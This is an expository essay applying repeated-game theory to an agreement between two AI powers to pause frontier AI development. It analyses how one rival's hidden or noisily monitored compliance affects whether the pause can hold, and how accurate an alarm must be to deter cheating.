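# Repeated-game cooperation when only one rival's compliance can be monitored

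## The repeated game and the ways of observing a rival

In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice again and again, and each can base its current action on what it has learned about the past. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, a set of MIT lecture notes, calls such games economists' basic model of long-run relationships. Economists have applied them to cartels, to firms and their suppliers, and to the promises of governments. The theory explains how parties may keep a bargain that no court can enforce. Each complies because the other would otherwise stop complying. This explanation depends heavily on observation, since a party cannot respond to a breach it has not noticed.

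Suppose that two AI powers, either states or companies, agree to pause the development of frontier AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the best that now exist. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would most like to continue alone while the other pauses. One of them, the open rival, works in plain view, so the other would notice a breach at once. The other, the closed rival, can hide much of what it does, and the evidence about it is poor, late or missing. The question is whether the pause can hold under these conditions.

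### One round of the game

In each round, both rivals simultaneously choose to pause or advance. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the open rival's listed first. Higher payoffs are better.

| | Closed rival pauses | Closed rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Open rival pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Open rival advances** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the game is played only once, the pause fails because both rivals advance. If the closed rival pauses, the open rival gets 5 by advancing and 3 by pausing. If the closed rival advances, the open rival gets 1 by advancing and 0 by pausing. Advancing yields more in both cases, so it is the open rival's dominant action, and the same is true for the closed rival. It is also each side's static best reply, the action that gives the highest payoff in the current round when a player ignores all later rounds. Both rivals therefore get 1, although both would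 get 3 if they paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and one round of it is the stage game, the unit that repeats.

The rivals have identical payoffs here, so any difference in how they behave must come from the difference in what each can see. Real rivals are unlikely to have identical payoffs.

### What repetition adds

The round now repeats, with no fixed end. How much the prospect of future rounds can restrain a player today depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, traces δ to impatience, measured by a rate of time preference ρ, and to the chance ω that the game stops after the current round. Together they give δ = (1 − ω)/(1 + ρ), so a 5 per cent rate of time preference and a 5 per cent chance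 of ending yield a δ of about 0.905.

The running example uses δ = 0.9. If δ reflected only the risk that the agreement ends, the agreement would have a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round and would last ten rounds on average. A pause might end because of a change of government or a technical development that makes the agreement irrelevant. Even a very patient government may therefore have a low δ if it doubts that the agreement will last.

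A trigger strategy puts the future to use. The permanent version, which game theorists call grim trigger, runs as follows: pause in the first round, go on pausing as long as both sides always have, and after any advance by anyone, advance for ever. Suppose both rivals adopt it and each sees everything the other does. It helps to express the value of a whole stream of payoffs as a per-round average, which means multiplying the discounted sum by (1 − δ). Pausing for ever is then worth 3. A rival that breaks the pause collects 5 once and 1 in every round afterwards, which is worth 5(1 − δ) + δ. It keeps the pause if

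3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. At 0.9 the comparison is not close, because breaking the pause brings an average of 1.4 against 3.

A breach gains 2 in the current round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). When δ is exactly one half, the discounted later losses add up to 2, the same as the gain. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) state the general rule in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. If payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1, mutual defection 0 and a lone defection 1 + g, cooperation in every round is possible if δ is at least g/(1 + g). In the pause game g equals 1, so the threshold is one half.

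The calculation did not use the table's payoff of 0 for a side that pauses while the other advances. Rasmusen points out that this payoff has no bearing on the critical discount rate, because a player who is considering breaking a working agreement will never receive it. Arguments about a pause often dwell on how terrible it would be to be deceived. That loss matters a great deal to whether a side dares to sign, but under perfect observation it does not affect how likely the other side is to cheat.

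The punishment also doesn't have to last forever. At a δ of 0.9, two rounds of mutual advance before a return to the pause are enough to make cheating a net loss, because the cheat gains 2 but then loses 1.8 and 1.62 in present terms. Under perfect observation, the length of the punishment hardly matters because nobody breaks the pause, so the punishment is never carried out.

Wolitzky lists three requirements for sustaining anything better than the one-round outcome. The players must be patient, they must have enough information for rewards and punishments to depend on actions, and the punishments must be credible. In the pause game at 0.9, the players are more than patient enough. The punishment is also credible, because once both sides expect an advance, advancing is each one's best reply. But when a rival is closed, the other side lacks the information to make rewards and punishments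 depend on that rival's actions.

### A known last round

The argument so far assumes that the rounds never end. Suppose instead that the pause lasts exactly twenty rounds and both sides know it. No round follows the twentieth, so both sides advance in it. In round nineteen, both know they will advance in round twenty whatever they do now. Since holding back can't be rewarded and advancing can't be punished any further, both advance again. The same reasoning applies to round eighteen and every round before it. This is called backward induction, and it gives the same result for a thousand rounds as for twenty.

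A long game with a fixed end therefore differs in kind from an open-ended one. Rasmusen compares a game of exactly eight rounds with one that has a constant chance of ending and an expected length of eight. After seven rounds, the fixed game has one round left, while the uncertain one, if it is still going, has an expected eight left, as it did at the start. He also warns that the results supporting cooperation fail if the chance of ending rises towards certainty over time, even though no round is ever known to be the last. This bears on any pause meant to bridge a gap until some event. An advance might also end the game by giving one side a lead that the other can never undo, and threats about later rounds would then lose their force.

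Backward induction's prediction that cooperation unravels in finite games is fragile. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, acknowledge that anecdotes and experiments both point to cooperation in long finite games. They build on other theorists' explanation that each player is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs or possible actions. If there is even a slight chance that a rival will cooperate until betrayed, it can be worthwhile to keep that rival cooperating until near the end. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a suitable choice of this "irrational" type, however improbable, can support any outcome that an endless game would allow. The risk of unravelling is still a reason to avoid a treaty that lapses on a fixed date with no prospect of renewal, since in the final rounds a side has no future benefit to gain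 by complying.

### The folk theorem, and what it leaves open

The calculation for the pause game is one instance of a much wider result. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used the same threat of reverting for ever to the one-round equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Maskin's restatement, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than a one-round equilibrium would. Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that, in two-player games, the outcome need only give each player more than its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff its rival can hold it to when the player makes its best reply. Results of this kind are called folk theorems.

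The stronger version adds a great deal in some games, because players can hurt each other more than they do in the one-round equilibrium. It adds nothing in the pause game. A rival that faces an advance can always secure a payoff of 1 by advancing too, so its minimax payoff equals its payoff from the race. No punishment is therefore harsher than resuming the race, and if that threat cannot sustain a full pause, no other punishment can.

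Perfect observation and patience therefore make a lasting pause possible, but they do not make it likely. Mutual advance in every round remains an equilibrium at any discount factor, because a side that expects the other to always advance does best to advance as well. Lopsided bargains can also be equilibria. For example, the two sides might have an understanding that the closed rival may advance in every fourth round while the open rival always pauses. The closed rival then averages a payoff of about 3.5 and the open rival about 2.25. If δ is 0.9 and the penalty for a breach is permanent racing, neither side gains by breaking the understanding.

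Rasmusen writes that if players are patient enough, any pattern of play over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can belong to some equilibrium. The theory is therefore consistent with ten years of restraint or ten years of racing. He advises modellers to show why their favoured equilibrium is better than the many others, not just that it exists. Wolitzky notes that analysts sometimes assume players will coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium where there is one. That assumption does not obviously suit two governments that distrust each other. The theory is more useful for showing when a pause cannot last, because goodwill at the signing will not sustain a pause that no equilibrium supports.

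### Kinds of monitoring

The discussion so far has assumed perfect observation. Without that assumption, each round's pair of actions generates a pair of signals, one for each rival, with probabilities that depend on the actions. Wolitzky's definitions are based on how these signals behave.

Under *perfect monitoring* each player's signal is the list of actions taken. Under *public monitoring* both players always receive the same signal, which may be only a noisy indication of what they did. The standard example is firms that all see one market price, which depends partly on their output and partly on random changes in demand. Under *private monitoring* the players' signals can differ, as when a firm sees only its own sales and must guess from them whether a competitor has secretly cut prices. Wolitzky treats private monitoring as the general case, which contains the other two. Most writers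 use the name more narrowly, which is more convenient. They mean the situation that *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004) describes, where players may receive different noisy information. Folk theorems also exist for noisy public signals, under further conditions.

Aoyagi and colleagues show how small the change from public to private monitoring can be. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player's action produces a signal that is right nine times in ten. Under public monitoring both players see both signals, while under private monitoring each sees only the signal about the other's action and doesn't know what signal its own action produced. The amount of noise is the same, but under private monitoring the players no longer share knowledge of whether something has gone wrong, so they lose the ability to start and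 stop a punishment together.

These definitions treat the two sides alike. In the one-sided forms, both rivals always know what the open rival did, and only the closed rival's action is in doubt. In the table below, an alarm is any signal suggesting that the closed rival has advanced.

| Form of one-sided monitoring | What the open rival learns about the closed rival | What the closed rival knows of this |
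|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | Nothing | That there was nothing to see |
| Noisy and public | An alarm, sometimes false, sometimes missing | Whether the alarm sounded |
| Noisy and private | The same unreliable alarm | Not whether it sounded |
| Delayed | The true action, some rounds later | When the news will arrive |

Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, uses the terms "partial", "semi-standard" and "network" monitoring for structures in which players see each action either perfectly or not at all, which covers the unobserved case. Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, model the noisy private case with a customer and a seller who meet repeatedly. Both see whether the customer buys, but only the customer learns the quality of what arrives. Good produce sometimes spoils on the way, so a bad delivery does not prove that the seller was dishonest. The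 seller never learns what the customer found. The same structure of observation applies to rivals, with the open rival as the customer and the closed rival as the seller. Monitoring would be public if a meter at a data centre reported to both capitals, and private if an intelligence source reported to only one of them.

If the open rival pauses and receives 0 where it expected 3, it can tell that the other side cheated, even without a signal. Wolitzky avoids this problem by treating the numbers in the table as expected payoffs and letting the payoff a player actually experiences depend only on its own action and its signal. He cautions that this reading is not always available. It fails when there is no signal, because the open rival's payoff would still have to vary with something it cannot see. In that case, one has to assume that the stakes build up unseen. This assumption is not far-fetched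 for a pause, where a rival's secret advance would worsen the victim's strategic position, and the victim might not be able to tell from events for some time.

### Three troubles that look alike

People who say that a rival "cannot be trusted" may mean that they cannot see what it does, that they do not know what it wants, or that they would find out too late. Game theory treats these as separate problems. In the glossary to an article on reputation, Mailath (2007) uses "imperfect monitoring" for games in which past actions are not public information, and "complete information" for games in which every player's characteristics are common knowledge. Players can know each other's characteristics without being able to observe each other's past actions, and vice versa.

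The difference matters because inspectors can help with unseen actions but do much less about unknown aims. Suppose the closed rival privately values a lone advance at 9, not 5. The condition for keeping the pause becomes 3 ≥ 9(1 − δ) + δ, which raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.75. At a δ of 0.6, this rival would cheat even in full view of the inspectors. The open rival would see the breach but, having assumed a value of 5, would not have expected it.

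A detection method that is certain to expose every secret advance may still deter none of them if exposure comes after the response window has closed, when no response can restore the other side's position. Rather poor evidence may be worth having if it arrives quickly.

The labels "open" and "closed" describe who can see what, and either can apply to any country or company. The same rival can be open about one activity and closed about another. A government whose large computing sites are easy to count may be closed about what runs inside them, and a company that publishes its methods may keep its training schedule secret. Two rivals can each be the closed one in some respect, and a change in the law, in technology or in the other side's intelligence service can make a closed rival open, or an open one closed, during an agreement.

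## A rival that cannot be seen at all

Suppose the closed rival is completely hidden. Nothing the open rival observes, whether a satellite image, a leaked memo or a movement in chip prices, depends on whether the closed rival paused or advanced. The closed rival still sees every move the open rival makes. In the running example, the pause then fails, however patient the two sides are.

### Why the closed rival always advances

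The open rival can base its later actions only on its own past actions and the signals it has received. By assumption, those signals are equally likely whether the closed rival paused or advanced, so the open rival's later actions are too.

Suppose the closed rival plans to pause in some round. It could instead advance in that round and then behave exactly as if it had paused. The open rival's later play would stay the same, so the closed rival's later payoffs would too. Its payoff in the current round would rise, because advancing is its dominant action. The closed rival therefore never pauses in equilibrium. This holds for any discount factor, because the discount factor changes only the weight on later payoffs, which are the same either way.

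The open rival knows the closed rival's payoffs and can follow the same reasoning. It expects the closed rival to advance in every round, and against an advance it gets 0 by pausing and 1 by advancing. The closed rival could offer only its own pauses in return for restraint, and it never pauses. The open rival can secure 1 per round by always advancing and has no way to get more. The only equilibrium outcome is therefore that both rivals advance in every round.

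In *General properties of long-run supergames*, Renault and Tomala (2011) find that when neither player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma observes anything about the other, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome, for any game length and discount factor. The outcome is the same when only the closed rival is hidden, even though it can see the open rival clearly.

Hardly any real rival is totally invisible, so it matters whether the result survives a little evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that it does. In any equilibrium of a repeated game with noisy signals, for any way a player might cheat,

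deviation gain ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

The deviation gain is what cheating would add to the player's average one-round payoff. Detectability measures how far cheating shifts the probabilities of the signals, and payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies over the course of play. If detectability is zero, the largest gain a player can be giving up is also zero, as just proved. If detectability is small compared with 1 − δ, players behave almost as they would if the game lasted only one round.

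A faint signal supports little cooperation. Suppose an alarm sounds in 5 per cent of rounds when the closed rival pauses and in 5.7 per cent when it advances. Suppose also that the closed rival observes the open rival with some tiny error, since the theorem does not cover perfect observation. With the running example's payoffs and a δ of 0.9, the inequality implies that the closed rival pauses in fewer than 6 per cent of rounds, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily. Wolitzky explains that patience does not help more than this because a player's whole future cannot depend on each round's signal.

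The same limit applies when a neutral mediator collects all the signals and privately advises each player what to do. To sustain a pause when one government's compliance cannot be observed, an international agency would have to bring in new evidence, because pooling what the two governments already knew would not be enough.

### The same behaviour from players with no future

The hidden rival has a long future, but its current action cannot affect that future, so it behaves like a player with none. In *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) study one long-lived player who meets a succession of opponents, each of whom plays a single round knowing everything that happened before. These short-lived opponents always choose a static best reply. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where both sides move at once, they cheat in every round, so the long-lived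 player cheats too.

Their first proposition gives a general rule that holds at any discount factor. The long-lived player's payoff must come from rounds in which the opponents play static best replies, and it cannot fall below the lowest payoff such opponents could hold it to. Here the open rival is the long-lived player. When the closed rival plays its static best reply, the open rival gets 0 or 1, and it can always secure 1, so it gets exactly 1.

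If nobody can see what a regime does, its stability does nothing to support an agreement, even if its leaders expect to be in office for decades. The open rival may as well be dealing with a new government every round, each one out of office before anyone can respond to what it did.

The comparison fails if the short-lived player moves first. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that cooperation then becomes possible, because the long-lived player can answer within the same round and punish cheating immediately. The open rival can't do this to a hidden opponent because it can't see the opponent's move. If the short-lived player moves second, it cheats as before. This case is closer to a common proposal for AI, in which one country pauses first, in full view, to set an example. With the running example's payoffs, the hidden rival would see the pause and advance.

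### What counts as undetectable

The proof treated an action as undetectable if it left the other side's signals unchanged, but in some games such an action can still be detected. Ehud Lehrer, in *Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions*, studied the general problem of players who cannot see each other's actions directly. Hillas and Liu (1995), in *Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring*, explain his ideas clearly and then extend them to random signals.

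Lehrer calls two actions indistinguishable if they produce the same signal for the other player, whatever that player does. The other player can still detect a switch between indistinguishable actions, because the switch may leave the cheat with less information. In the same way, a teacher who does not take attendance can find out who was absent by asking what the lecture was about. Lehrer therefore calls a deviation undetectable only if the new action is indistinguishable from the old one and leaves the player at least as well informed about the other player.

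With these two conditions he could say exactly what very patient players can achieve. He assumes that they care only about their long-run average payoff and may receive private signals from an outside device before play begins. They can then sustain a pattern of play if and only if it gives each player at least its minimax payoff and offers neither a profitable undetectable deviation.

This theorem requires each player to be able to learn something about the other, so it doesn't cover a wholly hidden rival. Hillas and Liu set such games aside as "quite easy to deal with". But Lehrer's two conditions show why the hidden rival's advance goes undetected. The open rival can't tell an advance from a pause, and the hidden rival sees the open rival equally well whether it advances or pauses.

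They also suggest a possible solution, which is to give a complying side knowledge that a cheat would lack. For example, the agreement could require the closed rival to spend each round running a long calculation chosen by the open rival, on computers that could not train a frontier model at the same time. A correct answer would be evidence of a pause. But the closed rival could defeat the scheme by keeping a second, secret set of computers.

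### Harm as a signal

A victim may also learn of cheating from the harm it causes. In *Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions and Observable Payoffs*, Lehrer studies players who cannot watch each other but learn their own payoff after every round. In the pause game, this would be as good as perfect observation, because the open rival could infer the other side's action from any of its own four possible payoffs. The permanent trigger strategy would then work without inspectors.

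This requires the payoff to arrive in a form the player can recognise, and soon enough to act on. That cannot happen in the running example, where the stakes are assumed to build up unseen.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a race in which both the prize for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and the damage from reckless development come only when AGI arrives. The report defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. If a hidden rival is overtaking a country, the country sees no drop in its payoff before AGI arrives. By the time it can learn from its payoff that it has fallen behind, there may be no later round in which to respond.

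In practice, some of the harm could become visible earlier, for example if the rival's products suddenly improved or it began to win over customers. A rival that used its new systems only internally would show fewer of these signs.

### When pausing is the best reply anyway

The agreement could hold without any monitoring in one case, when the hidden rival's static best reply to a pause is also to pause. The proof shows only that a hidden rival plays a static best reply, which happens to be an advance in the running example.

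The basic RAND model shows when this might be so. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The baseline is cautious development, a milder restraint than a pause. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of losing control of the system, of misuse, or of conflict between great powers.

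A country whose rival stays at the baseline expects 0.5A + 0.5B if it does the same, and (1 − x)A + xB − c if it accelerates. It gains from accelerating when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, it comes to 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. The table shows the expected payoffs for one cost below this threshold and one above it.

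| | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates alone | 6.6 for it, 3.4 for the other | 5.6 for it, 2.4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 4 each |

If the cost is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a hidden rival will accelerate. If the cost is 2, a country that expects the other to hold back does best to hold back too, even when no one can see what it does.

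Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium when the cost is 2, and at any higher cost. If one country accelerates, both incur c whatever the other does, so holding back only lowers the other's chance of winning. Even a country that thinks the race could be catastrophic may therefore join it.

If a country believes that the other will stay at the baseline with probability p, accelerating raises its expected prizes by 1.6 and its expected damage by pc, because its own choice causes the damage only when the other would have held back. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if p is at least 1.6/c, which is 80 per cent when c is 2 and 40 per cent when c is 4.

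One-sided visibility can help here, although it was useless in the running example. If the open rival commits first and the closed rival can see the commitment, then with a cost of 2 the closed rival does best by matching it. It gets 6 rather than 5.6 by answering restraint with restraint, and 4 rather than 2.4 by answering acceleration with acceleration. The open rival can foresee both replies, so it chooses restraint and both get 6. Whether it makes sense to set an example therefore depends on which side of the threshold the closed rival is on.

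Whether the closed rival holds back depends on its own estimate of the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks alike, and they list this among the assumptions that later work might relax. For a hidden rival, it seems the most important one to relax. If the open rival puts the cost at 2 and the closed rival puts it at 1, the closed rival will accelerate while the open rival holds back. The same could happen if the closed rival agreed about the total danger but expected most of it to fall on others.

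Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs both a shared view of the risks and some way to verify commitments. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as precedents. Above the threshold, verification would be easier than usual, because each side would need reassurance that the other was holding back, but neither would be looking for a chance to cheat.

### Trust in place of sight

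The open rival will rarely know whether the closed rival is trustworthy. In the running example, it assigns probability μ to the closed rival being trustworthy. A trustworthy rival prefers to comply as long as the open rival does, perhaps because it values a lone advance at 2 instead of 5, but it would respond to a visible advance by advancing forever. An untrustworthy rival always advances. The open rival learns nothing about which type it faces as the rounds go by, so μ never changes.

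If the open rival always pauses, it gets 3 per round from a trustworthy rival and 0 from an untrustworthy one, an average of 3μ. If it always advances, it gets 1 per round from an untrustworthy rival. From a trustworthy one it gets 5 once and 1 afterwards, which at a δ of 0.9 averages 1.4. Its overall average is 1.4μ + (1 − μ), or 1 + 0.4μ. Pausing is at least as good if

3μ ≥ 1 + 0.4μ,

so μ must be at least 1/2.6, or about 0.385.

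The required μ is low enough that the open rival would pause even though it thought cheating more likely than not, but it depends heavily on the payoff from being deceived. In the running example, a side that pauses alone gets 0, only 1 less than it would get in an open race. If that payoff were −5, the required μ would rise to about 0.79. This payoff had no effect on whether the pause could last under perfect observation, but it may be decisive here because the open rival might receive it in every round. More patience would not help much, because with the original payoffs the threshold is 1/(4δ − 1), which never falls below one third.

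Even a trustworthy closed rival must also be ready to retaliate in order to deter the open one. If the closed rival kept pausing whatever happened, the open rival could advance and collect 5 from it in every round, and no value of μ would make pausing worthwhile.

The hardest assumption to accept is that the untrustworthy rival is never exposed. Years of apparent compliance should not raise the open rival's confidence, because they would look the same if the closed rival had been cheating throughout. Declarations of compliance should not raise it either, because an untrustworthy rival gets 5 when the open rival believes it and 1 when it doesn't, so it will make the same declarations as an honest one.

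Repeated reports can carry information in some other settings. *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) studies an informed adviser, such as an expert who reports on a series of projects, and a decision maker who sees neither the true state nor the resulting payoffs. The decision maker can still compare the reports with the known long-run share of good projects, and stop listening to an adviser who praises too many. If both are patient enough, this check can keep the adviser honest most of the time. It works because chance determines project quality at a known rate. The closed rival chooses its own actions, so its reports cannot be compared with such a rate, and an honest rival would report a pause in every round.

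If cheating were exposed after even one round, the required μ would fall from 0.385 to about 0.06. The open rival could pause once, then advance for ever if the other side had cheated. Against an untrustworthy rival it would get 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, an average of 0.9, compared with 0 from pausing permanently. This calculation still assumes that the untrustworthy rival would cheat knowing it would be exposed, but a rival with the running example's payoffs would not do so at a δ of 0.9.

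## Noisy evidence about one rival: how good an alarm must be

A closed rival's secret training run still uses electricity and needs staff, and outsiders will occasionally see signs of this. Suppose both sides observe whether an alarm sounds at the end of each round. The alarm sounds with probability q (the detection rate) if the closed rival has advanced, and with probability f (the false-alarm rate) if it has paused.

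### An alarm that never sounds falsely

Take f to be zero at first. The two sides can use the permanent trigger strategy with the alarm in place of direct sight: both pause until the alarm sounds or the open rival visibly advances, and then both advance for ever. A closed rival that secretly advances once gets 5 in that round. With probability q it then faces a race worth 1 per round, and otherwise the pause continues and is worth 3. It complies if

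3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ[q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3],

which simplifies to

q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At a δ of 0.9 the alarm needs a detection rate of only 0.11, so it can miss eight secret advances in nine. This rate is enough because a permanent race means a loss of 18 in present value, and a one-in-nine chance of losing 18 cancels a certain gain of 2. The alarm must be better when rivals are less patient. At a δ of 0.7 the detection rate must be at least 0.43, and at 0.5 the alarm must catch every advance.

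Some evidence rules out innocence. Kosenok (2005), in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, considers two firms that see the same market price, which random shocks can move only within a fixed range. A price below anything that compliance could produce proves that somebody has cheated. If the range is narrow enough, the firms can keep to the cartel output in every period with no more patience than they would need under perfect observation. For a pause, the equivalent would be a product on sale that nobody could have built without breaking the agreement. Most evidence about a closed rival is weaker because it usually has a possible innocent explanation.

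### Why the detection rate is not enough

Once the alarm can sound falsely, a pause is worth less than 3, because sooner or later it will end by mistake. Its average value V under permanent punishment satisfies

V = 3(1 − δ) + δ[f × 1 + (1 − f)V],

which gives V − 1 = 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δf). A secret advance adds 2(1 − δ) to the closed rival's average payoff and raises the chance of an alarm from f to q. An alarm costs the rival V − 1 from the next round onwards. It therefore complies if

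2(1 − δ) ≤ δ(q − f)(V − 1),

and putting in the value of V − 1 turns this into

q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2f.

If the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, the alarm must detect at least 21 per cent of advances. The alarm in the running example detects 30 per cent, so it meets this requirement.

The closed rival weighs the difference between q and f because it faces the risk f whatever it does. An alarm that sounded in 90 per cent of rounds, whether or not the rival advanced, would catch nine advances in ten but deter none. Similarly, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note that, in the standard theory of law enforcement, convicting the innocent undermines deterrence just as acquitting the guilty does.

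In the pause game a false alarm does more damage than a missed advance, which is why f appears twice in the condition. False alarms narrow the gap between how cheats and compliers are treated, and they also make the pause less worth preserving, so a cheat has less to lose. Each extra percentage point of false alarms therefore requires two extra points of detection. Even as players become more patient and δ approaches 1, so that the first term vanishes, q must still be at least twice f.

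A real rival can also choose how much to cheat. Suppose a small secret project gains the rival 1 instead of 2 and sets off the alarm in 12 per cent of rounds, against 5 per cent under compliance. The gain is halved, but the added chance of an alarm falls by almost three quarters, from 25 percentage points to 7. At a δ of 0.9, permanent punishment deters the full advance but not the small project. Negotiators who test a monitoring system only against the largest possible breach may therefore approve one that does not deter smaller breaches.

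### What false alarms cost

With q at 0.30 and f at 0.05, V is about 2.38. The first false alarm comes after twenty rounds on average and starts a race that never ends, so each side loses a fifth of the value of the pause even though nobody cheats. The open rival loses as much as the closed one, although its conduct is not in doubt.

A permanent race is also a harsher penalty than this alarm needs. Let L be the amount by which an alarm lowers each side's average payoff from the next round on. The closed rival complies if 2(1 − δ) ≤ δ(q − f)L, so the smallest sufficient penalty is

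L = 2(1 − δ)/[δ(q − f)],

or 0.89 in the example. Permanent racing takes away 1.38.

Now let V stand for the best average that the two sides can reach while pausing and sharing any penalty equally. After a silent round they can do no better than to carry on with V, and after an alarm they drop to V − L. This gives

V = 3(1 − δ) + δ(V − fL).

Solving for V and putting in the smallest sufficient L gives

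V = 3 − 2f/(q − f) = 3 − 2/(q/f − 1).

In the example, q is six times f, so V is 2.6. A rougher calculation gives the same figure. Cheating gains the rival 2 and raises the risk of an alarm by 25 percentage points, so an alarm must lower the rival's payoff by 8 to cancel the gain. A complying rival takes that loss in one round out of twenty, an average of 0.4 per round, and 3 minus 0.4 is 2.6.

The discount factor has dropped out of the formula, so once the rivals are patient enough to sustain the pause, only a higher ratio of true to false alarms can reduce their losses, and more patience has no effect.

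The two sides can impose the smaller penalty by racing for a limited time and then returning to the pause. The race has to last eight rounds, because cheating would still be slightly profitable with seven. Eight rounds give an average of 2.59. If an alarm is too poor for a permanent race to deter cheating, milder penalties won't deter it either. No shared penalty can exceed a permanent race, so the minimum for q stays the same.

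The table shows why it is usually a mistake to make the alarm more sensitive and respond to it more gently. Suppose the alarm depends on a reading, perhaps of electricity use, that follows a bell curve from round to round and averages 1.12 standard deviations higher when the closed rival advances. The two sides choose the level at which the alarm sounds. Every row uses the same instrument and a δ of 0.9.

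| False-alarm rate f | Detection rate q | q needed | Average payoff, permanent race | Average payoff, best shared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.13 | no pause possible | no pause possible |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 2.69 | 2.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 2.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 2.05 | 2.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

The most sensitive setting catches more than three times as many advances as the setting with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, yet it leaves both sides much worse off. Pearce (1992), in a passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that when cartels punish a wider range of signals more mildly, they generally waste value, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. In the best symmetric scheme he describes, after every period the firms either restart their best equilibrium or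 begin their worst. For a pause, this means responding only to evidence that a compliant rival would rarely produce, and then responding hard. But if the two sides set the bar too high, as in the first row, the alarm sounds so seldom that even a permanent race cannot deter an advance.

Kim and Obara (2025), in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games*, reach a related result for very patient players. They find that a more informative signal that arrives only occasionally can support better outcomes than a less informative one that arrives every round, because patient players can ignore the empty rounds and wait. Suppose the constant alarm is replaced by an unannounced check in one round out of five, which detects nine advances in ten and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Over all rounds, q is only 0.18, but f is 0.002 and the best average rises to 2.98. With a check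 in only one round out of ten, q would fall to 0.09, which is too low when δ is 0.9 but high enough when δ is 0.95.

### Punishing a rival that everyone believes

In these equilibria, the closed rival never advances, so every alarm is false. The open rival knows this because it can work out the closed rival's best choice. The two must still race for eight rounds after each alarm. If they ignored the alarm, the closed rival could advance without being punished, and the next alarm might well be true.

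The race is a credible punishment, as it was under perfect observation, but both sides would gain by calling it off. When the alarm sounds, going through with the race is worth about 1.69 on average to each side, while returning at once to the pause is worth 2.59. The theory assumes that both sides go through with it, but two governments that can talk to each other will be tempted to call it off, and each time they do, they weaken the threat.

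In practice, the open rival would rarely be so sure of the other's innocence. If it initially put the chance that the closed rival was advancing at 10 per cent, one alarm would raise this to 40 per cent. The higher estimate makes a response easier to justify at home but no more effective as a deterrent, because deterrence depends only on what the closed rival expects to happen after an alarm.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out this logic for cartels. Punishment never happens in models with perfect observation, yet real cartels had price wars. George Stigler had identified secret price cutting as the main obstacle to collusion, and Green and Porter set out to show how firms that could not see each other's conduct might still police themselves.

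In their model, several firms sell the same product. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees the market price, but not the other firms' output or the random changes in demand. A low price may therefore mean that a firm has overproduced or that demand has fallen. The firms agree to restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger price. When it falls below, they start a price war, in which they all produce their ordinary competitive quantities for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to prices in the meantime. Then they restrict output again. For this to be an equilibrium, the profit from producing slightly more must equal the expected loss from making a price war slightly more likely.

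No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows that a low price reflects weak demand. Green and Porter ask why the firms do not then overlook low prices. They answer that all the firms understand the incentives: without the price wars, restraint would no longer be each firm's best choice the rest of the time. Price wars therefore help sustain the cartel, although they are usually read as a sign that it has broken down. Similarly, a pause that both sides occasionally suspended and then resumed might be working as intended, although an outsider could not easily tell it from one that was failing.

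Green and Porter list the conditions an industry must meet for their model to apply, and some fit a pause better than others. Everyone must see the same signal, so that all the firms start and stop the punishment together. The public alarm meets this condition. The industry must also be stable over time, which is hard to say of AI. Finally, the firms must be unable to single out a suspect. They control only their output, and a low price hurts every seller. In a pause with one closed rival, however, the alarm can point only to that rival, so penalties could compensate the open rival instead of hurting both.

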